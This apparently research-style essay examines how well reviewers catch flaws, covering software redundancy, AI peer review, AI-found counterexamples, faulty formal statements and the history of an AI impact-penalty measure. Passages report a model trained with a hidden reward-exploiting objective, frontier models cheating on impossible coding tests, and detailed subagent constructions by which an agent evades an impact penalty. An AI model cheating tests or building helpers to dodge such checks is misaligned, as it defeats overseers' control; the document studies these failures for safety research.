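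Some engineers had hoped to check programs with little effort by running two separate versions on many inputs and investigating only when the outputs differed. This method misses any error that both versions make.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had developed the multi-version method, and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students taking a course, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. They also claimed that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had given different results.

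Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said the 200 tests were only an entry check, because the students had already tested their own programs. They also said that the UCLA study cited as contradicting them had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Its specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the versions more alike. Experience did not prevent shared mistakes either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional work made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience.

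Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which had reached the same conclusion. In another experiment, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who design tests are likely to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

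Knight and Leveson's reply answers the specific criticisms well, but they claimed only that independence failed for one small program and did not show how strongly failures would be correlated elsewhere. Lyu, one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

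### A hidden objective in a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model a flaw by training it to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken. Four teams who did not know about the flaw then investigated the model. Three of them, who could examine the model's internal parameters and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth team, who could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

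Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The difference in access matters more, because the training data included documents describing the reward models' errors, and a team that searched the data could find the objective. Reviewers of a safety definition have no such documents to lead them to a counterexample that its drafters never thought of.

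### AI reviewers

AI models can review a paper for less than a dollar, which makes planted-error experiments much easier to run. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the weakest found 30, and all eleven together found 93.

Running the same model on the papers three times uncovered no further errors, so its misses were not just bad luck. Different systems found different errors, but they also shared blind spots. All eleven missed the same 7 of the 100 errors, whereas the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500 if they had worked independently at their measured rates. If 7% of unsound definitions fell in a shared blind spot like this, a definition with a 0.1 probability of being sound could not rise above about 0.61,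 however many such reviews found no flaw.

All seven of these errors were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Counterexamples to safety definitions often come from omissions too. The 5-metre rule, for example, measures distance correctly but leaves out danger, and a reviewer has to notice the omission.

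Litvak used an AI model to match the systems' comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. He did not measure false alarms. The most successful system made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of the comments that matched no planted error were valid.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, including wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations. The best detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Results depended heavily on the instructions. When three leading models were given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, they detected between 12% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics.

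Detection also depended on the kind of error. In astrophysics, the best system found 47% of the citation errors, and no other found more than 27%. Only the best system was required to read the cited papers. Another could have looked them up but never did.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues gave the reviewers clean copies of the same papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly not problems. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

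Errors of reasoning may be harder to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system, built on a small model, reported the error in 27% of the papers. In some others, it recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) made one change to each of a set of mathematical proofs and found that models were much worse at detecting the change in longer proofs.

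Other studies of proofs use mistakes that nobody planted. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses proofs written by AI models. *SnapJudge* (2026) uses proofs from withdrawn conference papers in which reviewers pointed out a flaw, and compares them with proofs reviewers called correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests whether a system can find the errors mathematicians found in AI-written solutions to research problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports results for the checker OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real.

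| Study | Flaws detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 | 73% of invalid proofs | 21% of valid proofs |
| *SnapJudge*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 17 flawed proofs | 2 of 13 control proofs |
| *Pseudo-Formalization* | 66% of 24 errors | 23% of reported errors |
| *Notes on Generative AI*, best version of OSVerify | 62–90% of invalid solutions, depending on the test set | at most 5% of valid solutions |

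Some of the detections in the first row were partly luck. When *AdvancedMathBench* also required GPT-5.5 to identify the right error for the right reason, its score on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%.

A clean review is weaker evidence of soundness when reviewers raise false alarms, because sound work is then less likely to pass. If reviewers reject unsound work with probability d and sound work with probability f, passing the review multiplies the odds of soundness by (1 − f)/(1 − d). For GPT-5.5 on these proofs, this factor is about 3, but it would be 3.7 if the model never raised a false alarm.

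OSVerify's developers wrote the report on it, so its results need independent confirmation, but their comparison shows how much the method of checking matters. They used a fairly weak model and allowed it to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. With that limit, a single judgement by the model was no better than accepting every solution on two of the three test sets. The same model rejected 58–85% of invalid solutions when used within OSVerify's basic design.

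*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small test in which standard checkers approved the same flawed proofs in repeated trials. A system that checked each step separately caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs, but it approved only eight of eleven valid ones.

Several clean reviews in a row can be misleading if they use similar methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by three leading AI systems found no error in the draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof, even though it ran on an older model than some of the earlier checkers. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns of the same problem when the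 agent that proposes a result and the agent that checks it share a mistaken lemma.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

Planted flaws can also help reviewers estimate how many flaws they have missed in a particular document. This method is called error seeding. Suppose someone plants 10 flaws in a long definition, and reviewers find 4 of them along with 6 native flaws, meaning flaws that were already there. The reviewers seem to find about 40% of flaws, so about 6/0.4 = 15 native flaws existed and 9 remain. In general,

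native flaws ≈ native flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found

Ten planted flaws are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers find 4 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from 12% to 74%. The estimated number of native flaws then ranges from 8 to about 49, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many native flaws they found.

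If the reviewers find no native flaws, the formula gives an estimate of zero, whatever their detection rate. The share of planted flaws they found is then more useful as an estimate of d. If d is 0.4, finding no native flaws raises the probability that the definition is sound from 0.1 to only 0.16. Even if the reviewers find all ten planted flaws, d could be as low as 0.74 with 95% confidence, and the probability would then rise to 0.30. Raising it to 0.9 requires a d of at least 0.988, and to show that d is that high, the reviewers would have to find about 250 planted flaws without missing one.

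Capture–recapture does not require planting anything. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. With two reviewers, the flaws that the first one finds are the marked fish. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then

total flaws ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If they find 8 and 6, with 4 in common, the estimate is 12. Together they have found 10, so about 2 remain.

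This assumes that a flaw found by the first reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Planted errors make it possible to measure this bias. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, two of the strongest systems found about 125 and 108 of the 177 errors. The published correlation between their results implies that both systems found about 87 of the same errors, so together they found about 146. The formula estimates a total of 155 errors, which would leave 9 unfound, but 31 were actually left.

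For numerical errors alone, the same two systems' results were almost uncorrelated, and the formula gives an estimate close to the correct total of 45. Capture–recapture can therefore work well when reviewers search in very different ways. But if two reviewers find nothing, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of. Reviewers with a similar background will probably think of many of the same kinds, so the share of planted flaws they find probably overstates how often they would find a kind that nobody has thought of yet.

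Planters can partly offset this by making familiar kinds of flaw hard to notice. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and he had to replace it. A detection rate therefore also depends on how hard the planters tried to hide the flaws, and reviewers might find a larger share of the native flaws in a careless first draft than of skilfully planted ones. That is less likely for a definition that has already passed several reviews, because its remaining flaws are the ones reviewers missed. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that shared faults may have been so common in their programs because testing had removed more of the other faults.

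Litvak considered correcting for the difference by weighting each type of error. For example, if reviewers find only 10% of the planted errors of some type, one could multiply the number of native errors they find of that type by ten to estimate the total. He points out that this fails for types that no reviewer finds, because the formula then divides by zero.

No published study appears to have planted flaws in a safety definition to test whether reviewers find them. The closest work concerns formal statements of mathematical theorems, which can be precise and still differ from what the mathematician meant. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated 50 published theorems into a formal language and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found translation mistakes in 11 of them. The reviewers had therefore missed mistakes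 in at least 22% of the translations, even though they could compare them with the published theorems.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested whether AI models can find mismatches between formal statements and the informal problems they are meant to express. The models found most of the mismatches but also raised many false alarms. They were much better at spotting explicit discrepancies than at judging whether a formal statement preserved the intended meaning. Reviewing a safety definition requires judging whether it preserves the intended meaning, usually without a complete informal text to compare it with.

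Such a test would be easiest to run in a narrow domain. In the warehouse with 1,000 possible deliveries, experimenters could check every delivery to establish that a definition is sound, and then remove a condition so that it permits one harmful delivery. They could give some reviewers the original and others the weakened version, without letting them check every delivery, and measure how often reviewers find the flaw and how often they raise a false alarm. For a general-purpose AI system, nobody has a definition that is known to be sound. Experimenters could still plant flaws and count how many of them reviewers find, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose for research papers, but they could not be sure that an unexpected objection was a false alarm.

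## What machine search finds after people have checked

People also find reviewers' mistakes when they search reviewed work again with a stronger method. Mathematics has a long record of such searches, and a counterexample there is usually easy to confirm once found.

### Conjectures that held in every case checked

In 1919, George Pólya considered how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Pólya conjecture states that for any n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. It holds for the first 900 million values of n. In 1958, C. Brian Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere, and mathematicians later found that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

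Someone who checked the cases in order would have had no warning of the first failure. Random sampling could have done better, because the conjecture fails for most values of n between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079, so ten thousand values drawn at random from below one billion would probably include a failure. But someone who sampled only values below 900 million would never have found one, and the reassuring bound from the rule of three would have applied only to that range.

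The Mertens conjecture concerns numbers with no repeated prime factor. Some have an even number of prime factors and others an odd number, and the conjecture is that the two counts up to n differ by less than √n for every n above 1. Thomas Stieltjes proposed it in a letter in 1885, and Franz Mertens in print in 1897. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. They calculated many zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and used them to prove that the difference must exceed √n for some n. Later computations checked every n up to 10¹⁶ and still found no counterexample.

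Haselgrove had also reasoned from the zeta function. A new method disproved both conjectures after extensive checking with the old one had found no counterexamples, as one would expect if the old method systematically missed some counterexamples.

### Refutations by AI systems

In 2021, the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to several open conjectures in graph theory. By 2026, people were using general-purpose language models to refute much better-known conjectures.

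The oldest was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It states that if a map defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes how others confirmed it. The paper presents a collection, led by Google DeepMind, of mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The collection contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample was found, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit. A formal proof showed that the counterexample refutes it.

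Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had conjectured was possible. Noga Alon and other mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a digest of it. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), experts had missed the construction, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged the result good enough for the strongest journals.

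Machine search has disproved a larger number of less famous conjectures. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, reports more than 15 counterexamples he found with OpenAI's GPT Pro models over twelve months. Four of them answer questions from a 2009 problem list by Julius Borcea and Petter Brändén. One of the four questions is whether certain coefficients of a polynomial can exceed a given bound. In the model's example, the coefficient is 7,125 and the bound is 5 × 1,281 = 6,405. Sra audited these results himself, but he published exact calculations that anyone can repeat.

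Not every claim is correct. Sra mentions that a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is reportedly invalid because the AI system used a kind of object that the conjecture excludes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists many more open problems that people say they resolved with AI, including a 1981 conjecture in logic that Google's Gemini Deep Think disproved. It treats the list as evidence of what people claim, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

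The age of a conjecture is also a poor measure of how hard people tried to refute it. Specialists may have spent eighty years trying to prove it, or it may have sat on a list of problems for seventeen years while few people worked on it. Experts worked steadily on the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, so those two are better evidence that a long search can miss a counterexample.

### How often the search succeeds

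Lists of refuted conjectures leave out the ones that AI systems tried and failed to refute. To learn how often a search succeeds, one has to choose the conjectures before running it.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one open conjecture from each. They gave all 200 conjectures to one OpenAI model, passed those it could not resolve to a second, and passed those still unresolved to a third. The second and third models also saw the earlier attempts. A typical attempt cost between 40 cents and two dollars.

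| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 (25%) | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 (13%) | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 (7%) | 11 |

A conjecture that had survived the first two attempts was less likely to be refuted by a counterexample than a fresh one, so survival was real evidence. But the third model still proposed counterexamples to about one in fifteen of these survivors. An AI reviewer judged that about 60% of the first two models' counterexamples were standard ones a specialist would try early, while five of the third model's six required a less obvious construction.

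No human expert checked these results. A new copy of the same model reviewed each model's answers, and it might repeat the original's mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the totals as a rate of solved problems. Many counterexamples broke a condition that whoever posed the conjecture had probably taken for granted. One was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample".

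Mathematicians may find such an answer unhelpful, because the conjecture they had in mind could still be true. It would matter for a safety definition, because an optimizer works under the rule as written. If we count only the counterexamples that passed the AI review, nearly 30% of the 200 conjectures were false as written. As a rough estimate, this suggests that s, the probability of soundness before any review, is at most about 0.7 for precise statements that experts have just published. It may well be lower for safety definitions, since their drafters are trying to capture something much vaguer.

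Results also depend on the budget. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran AI models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and accepted only proofs or disproofs that a computer could check. With up to $50 per conjecture, the best model resolved 147, or 30%. With up to $200, the best model on a random subset of 100 resolved 44%. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending and showed no clear sign of levelling off. A report that an AI system failed to refute a statement therefore means little unless it gives the budget.

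Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For almost half, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no references or links. Adamczewski also took the formal statements as he found them, and some that the models resolved may have been easy only because somebody had translated them wrongly.

Better-studied problems seem much harder to resolve. In the first runs that *Formal Conjectures* reports, three AI systems on modest budgets resolved none of a fixed set of 100 open problems. People and AI systems have since resolved 17 of them through larger efforts, but three of those had already been solved in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open, which produced 13 results. It warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because some of the results were existing solutions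 that the search had found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that Erdős Problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

These rates range from about 2% to 44%, probably largely because people had studied some of the problems more than others. A safety definition that a few dozen people have read for an afternoon has had about as much scrutiny as an obscure conjecture about integer sequences, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it would survive a machine search. The Erdős problems, most of which have survived, would be a better comparison if hundreds of specialists had spent decades trying to break the definition.

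### Formal statements that miss the intended meaning

A conjecture can be false even when it says exactly what its author meant. When people translate a mathematical problem into a language like Lean, the formal statement may also differ from what they meant, and the proof checker cannot detect the difference. A safety definition can also fail to match what its author intended.

Erdős Problem 918 shows how an unintended answer can arise. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The number of colours a graph needs is the fewest that can colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem also involves infinite sets, which come in different sizes, the three smallest being ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂.

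In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points could need ℵ₂ colours even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. Erdős's 1969 restatement of the problem omitted the words "at most". A draft Lean version followed that wording, so it considered only graphs in which every part with ℵ₁ points needs exactly ℵ₀ colours.

This small change makes the problem trivial. If a "part" of the graph may leave out lines as well as points, one can take ℵ₁ points and leave out all the lines between them. This part needs only one colour, not the required ℵ₀. No graph can meet the condition, so the answer is no, but the proof doesn't address the question Erdős and Hajnal asked. Commenters on a website that collects Erdős's problems noticed this. The Lean draft used a stricter meaning of "part", which keeps every line between the chosen points, but AlphaProof, an automated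 prover from Google DeepMind, found a trivial solution to that version too. The maintainers then changed "exactly" to "at most".

AlphaProof searched for any valid proof and didn't need to know what Erdős had meant. The unintended proof was much easier to find than an answer to his real question. An optimizer finds a counterexample to a safety definition in much the same way when it puts the bleach on the floor because this saves eight seconds.

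*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a similar error in another collection. To state that N is the smallest period of a sequence, someone wrote that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the condition was contradictory. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could establish the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

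In the best-known case, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 in 2025, but accounts of the result differ. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed this until it found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* also reports that the Lean statement contained an extra condition by mistake, but says the proof never used it. If so, that mistake did not help Aristotle, although the problem as written may, for some other reason, have been easier than the one Erdős intended.

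Sometimes the error is in the original text. *Formal Conjectures* uses Erdős Problem 728 as its example of a source that is mathematically wrong or clearly differs from what its author intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system is recognised as having solved on its own. To judge the solution, people also had to decide which question the AI should have answered.

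### How common faulty statements are

The *Formal Conjectures* collection contains 7,559 statements. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, and outside experts audited the first set before its release. The maintainers have still had to fix 291 statements that did not express the intended problem.

In 252 of these cases, or 87%, the original text was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation. Some of Lean's surprising conventions contribute to this, such as evaluating 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Another 23 errors came from conventions the original author left unstated. That share would probably be much larger for safety definitions, because a requirement like "the system does not resist being shut down" leaves far more unstated than a typical mathematical problem.

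A later audit of 100 statements from the collection gives a better idea of how many errors remain than the number fixed does. It found 14 that were unfaithful to the original problem, and the auditors consider this a minimum. AI audits found a similar rate, 22%, in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*.

Three of the 14 errors resemble an unsound safety definition, because the statement was weaker than the original and a prover could succeed without solving the intended problem. Four statements were impossible to prove, like a safety definition that forbids acceptable behaviour. The other seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard. At least 3% of these carefully reviewed statements were therefore too weak, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety.

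*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports a much larger audit. Its checking programs examined about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five collections and found 398 faults that a computer could confirm. These figures do not give a comparable rate, because many problems appeared in several versions and half of the faults came from one unsafe construction that a single collection used 199 times.

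The audit also tested how such errors affect the scores of AI provers. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose statements were provably faulty. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a collection containing weakened statements, the provers scored lower after corrections, because some of the original problems had been too easy. A single collection can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on the average score may partly cancel out.

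### Tests that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

Tests of AI systems have the same weakness. A set of software tests is a written definition of success, which a program meets by passing the tests. The people who write them want a program that does the task, but a program may pass without doing it.

When a program passes its tests, it is often unclear whether it did the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, and any pass is therefore cheating. Frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more often.

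These results fit the expectation that a fixed test becomes less reliable as the search against it grows stronger. They don't distinguish a model's ability to find an unintended way to pass from its tendency to use one. Also, a model given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, so cheating may be much rarer when an honest solution exists.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate depends on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated, and METR does not consider it robust.

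Other vetted tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that software developers had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that AI models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the full set.

OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing, so its audit was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. People may investigate an unexpected failure when a test rejects good work, but they usually move on when a test accepts bad work, because they see a success. Safety definitions create the same imbalance, so the faults people notice without searching are mostly the less dangerous ones. Users will complain about a robot that refuses to steady a toppling bookcase, but a rule that lets the robot move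 the bleach may go unnoticed until a child is hurt.

Mathematical tests have similar problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026 it released a version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. An error in the answer key causes both kinds of mistake, because the right answer is marked wrong and a wrong answer is marked right. Adamczewski reports that in July Epoch also removed two problems from a companion set of unsolved problems, because the programs used to check them might not recognise a correct solution.

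These figures show that expert review can leave many errors in a large set of short problems. They are weaker evidence about a single safety definition, which might get far more attention than any one of several hundred test questions. But a definition may be much more complicated, and it has no answer that mathematicians could work out independently and compare.

### Using the search as a reviewer

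Automated search can also help reviewers by finding unintended proofs. The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection's statements and read the resulting proofs and disproofs. Most of these reveal a badly stated problem. An easy solution to a supposedly hard problem is enough to make people recheck the wording, so the prover does not have to recognise the error itself.

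The maintainers also ask contributors to submit each new definition with small test statements whose answers they already know. These tests and supporting facts about the definitions make up more than a third of the collection. Drafters of safety definitions could do the same with a list of behaviours that people have already judged. A list that included "puts bleach beside a child" would immediately reveal the flaw in the 5-metre rule. Drafters would have to add every new counterexample to the list, and it could only catch the kinds of harm already on it.

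AI models can also compare a formal statement directly with the original text. In the audit of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, the instructions told the AI to look for subtle errors, including in the underlying definitions. They also suggested trying special cases, which can expose a mistake that a word-by-word comparison would miss.

When *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested such comparisons on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person would have to read about four warnings to find one real error. That is a reasonable amount of work for a single safety definition, but less reasonable for a collection of thousands of problems. The 91% applies only to types of error that the researchers had described to the model in advance.

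Researchers have begun to train models to find counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses one model to propose a counterexample and another to write a formal proof that it works. In one example, the researchers remove a condition from a statement, which leaves a claim with a known counterexample. The warehouse experiment, in which somebody weakens a sound definition in the same way, could measure such a model's detection probability.

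A prover is most useful for catching errors that make a statement much easier to prove or disprove. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, seven were still at least as hard as the original problem. A prover's failure to solve one of these would not reveal the error, however long it ran.

Possible counterexamples to safety definitions are also harder to check. A computer can fully verify a mathematical counterexample, but people still have to judge whether a behaviour that meets a safety definition is acceptable.

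## What happened to published safety definitions

Researchers have published far fewer safety definitions than mathematical conjectures, but some of these definitions have well-documented histories. Attainable utility preservation has the fullest record. Alex Turner proposed it in 2018 as a way to limit an AI system's impact on the world.

### Attainable utility preservation

An agent that gains power over its surroundings usually becomes better able to pursue many different goals, and one that breaks things usually becomes worse at some of them. Turner suggested penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, each of which describes a goal the agent isn't meant to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then devoted itself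 to that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its real task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and scale(s) keeps the penalty in proportion. A counterexample is a behaviour with little or no penalty that gives the agent a great deal of power.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reported in *Conservative Agency* that penalizing changes in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals made agents cautious but still effective. This worked even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated, so designers apparently did not have to know which goals mattered.

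In the discussion of the 2018 proposal, one critic doubted that the formula captured the idea of impact. Hearing that nobody could think of a counterexample was unlikely to ease such doubts, because the critic had usually looked for one already and found nothing convincing. Only an argument covering all possible cases would ease them. The critic also suspected, without proof, that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Turner replied that people had made little progress on impact measures partly because they believed such impossibility claims. He did not claim that his formula was already safe for very capable AI, and pointed out that he was one person who had worked on it for two months.

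### The subagent counterexample

In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent. In his example, a robot called A moves around a grid, one square per turn, and gets a reward for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain special squares. A robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers choose an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

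Suppose the red button is worth 100 and each turn of delay reduces a reward by 10%. If A is two moves from the nearest teleporter, it could reach the red button in three turns, so its attainable reward is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. Stepping one square closer would raise this to 81, a penalty of 8.1 before weighting. Stepping away would lower it to 65.6, a penalty of 7.3. With a large enough λ, the formula works as intended, and A zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

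Now suppose A can build a second robot from parts nearby. A stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so its attainable reward remains 72.9 and it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, A does nothing for ever. The formula compares A's action with doing nothing, so the difference is always zero. The second robot, which has no penalty, walks to a teleporter, becomes very powerful and presses the blue button. A prefers this plan whenever walking down the corridor would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

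A can switch the second robot on without a penalty, even though a powerful helper could carry A to the red button. In Armstrong's fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the second robot does nothing for its first two turns, and the formula registers no change because it looks only one turn ahead. If designers make the formula look further ahead, A can program the second robot to keep A's abilities constant as long as A follows the policy that the formula assumes, and to act without restriction once A does anything else. Armstrong's first version of this argument had a flaw, which he corrected after a reader pointed it out.

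Designers could instead compare the present with a world in which A had done nothing from the start. Armstrong answers this proposal with a different grid, where the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. A starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer than that, so alone it must take a long detour. A second robot can take the short route, because the formula measures only how soon A could get the red button pressed. This works only if the second robot ignores A's orders. If it would obey when A shouted "go south!", its position would count towards A's abilities.

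The trick does not defeat every version of the penalty. If the formula penalises only losses of ability, and A must give its only pair of legs to the second robot, A incurs the penalty because it can no longer reach the red button. Armstrong concluded that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. The general cause, he argued, is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions.

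### Turner's repair

Also in early 2020, Turner published a revised formula. He had noticed that auxiliary goals create their own loophole. If the auxiliary goal is survival, for example, the agent could build a machine that holds it back whenever it starts pursuing survival for its own sake. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay constant while its real power grew. Turner therefore dropped the auxiliary goals and measured the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. He wrote that this "should rule out tricks like those" Armstrong had found. A machine that kept the measured ability constant would also keep the agent from getting better at its real task, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

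Three further changes followed. Turner left out the reward from the current step, so that the agent would pay for gaining power but not for doing its job. He stopped penalising losses of ability, and he changed the scaling so that the penalty would not shrink as the agent became more powerful. If V(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from situation s onwards, the final penalty is

λ × max(E[V(next situation) after a] − E[V(next situation) after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

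In a small test world where a robot can disable its off-switch, the original formula allowed this for any λ up to 1, while the revised formula allowed it only for λ up to 0.125.

An appendix to the same post gives a counterexample to the revision. Armstrong had sent the counterexample to Turner privately, and Turner credits it originally to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose A needs ten turns to build a subagent. A programs it so that if A finishes on time, the subagent holds A back for one turn and then pursues their shared goal. If A finishes a turn late, the subagent starts on the goal at once. Whether A builds or pauses on a given turn, the subagent starts work on turn 12. The expected reward is the same, so the formula doesn't penalize building. Once the subagent exists, A does nothing and again incurs no penalty.

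Armstrong added that the underlying problem was still that the agent could restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do this.

### Two readings of the record

Turner thought the problem was probably solvable. People had repeatedly told him that some flaw doomed his approach, and each time the flaw had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to software. Under this rule, if five objections have all proved fixable, the next one has a 6/7 chance of being fixable too.

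This is a reasonable argument about a single objection, but a definition is sound only if every objection can be fixed. After five fixed objections, the rule gives only a 6/16 chance that the next ten are all fixable. The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. If five versions of a formula each had a loophole, the rule gives a 6/7 chance that the sixth has one.

The rule also assumes that the order of the objections is uninformative, but people tend to fix easy problems first. Turner acknowledged that this problem was probably harder than the earlier ones because it remained after all the other improvements, but he considered that weak evidence. The evidence seems stronger because he had expected one of those improvements to rule out exactly this kind of trick.

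Armstrong, who had found the loophole himself, argued that if "me, a human" could find ways around the penalty, a capable agent with many more possible actions could probably find them in harder cases. The agent wouldn't need a plan with no penalty, because any useful action is likely to incur some. A subagent only has to make the total lower than it would otherwise be.

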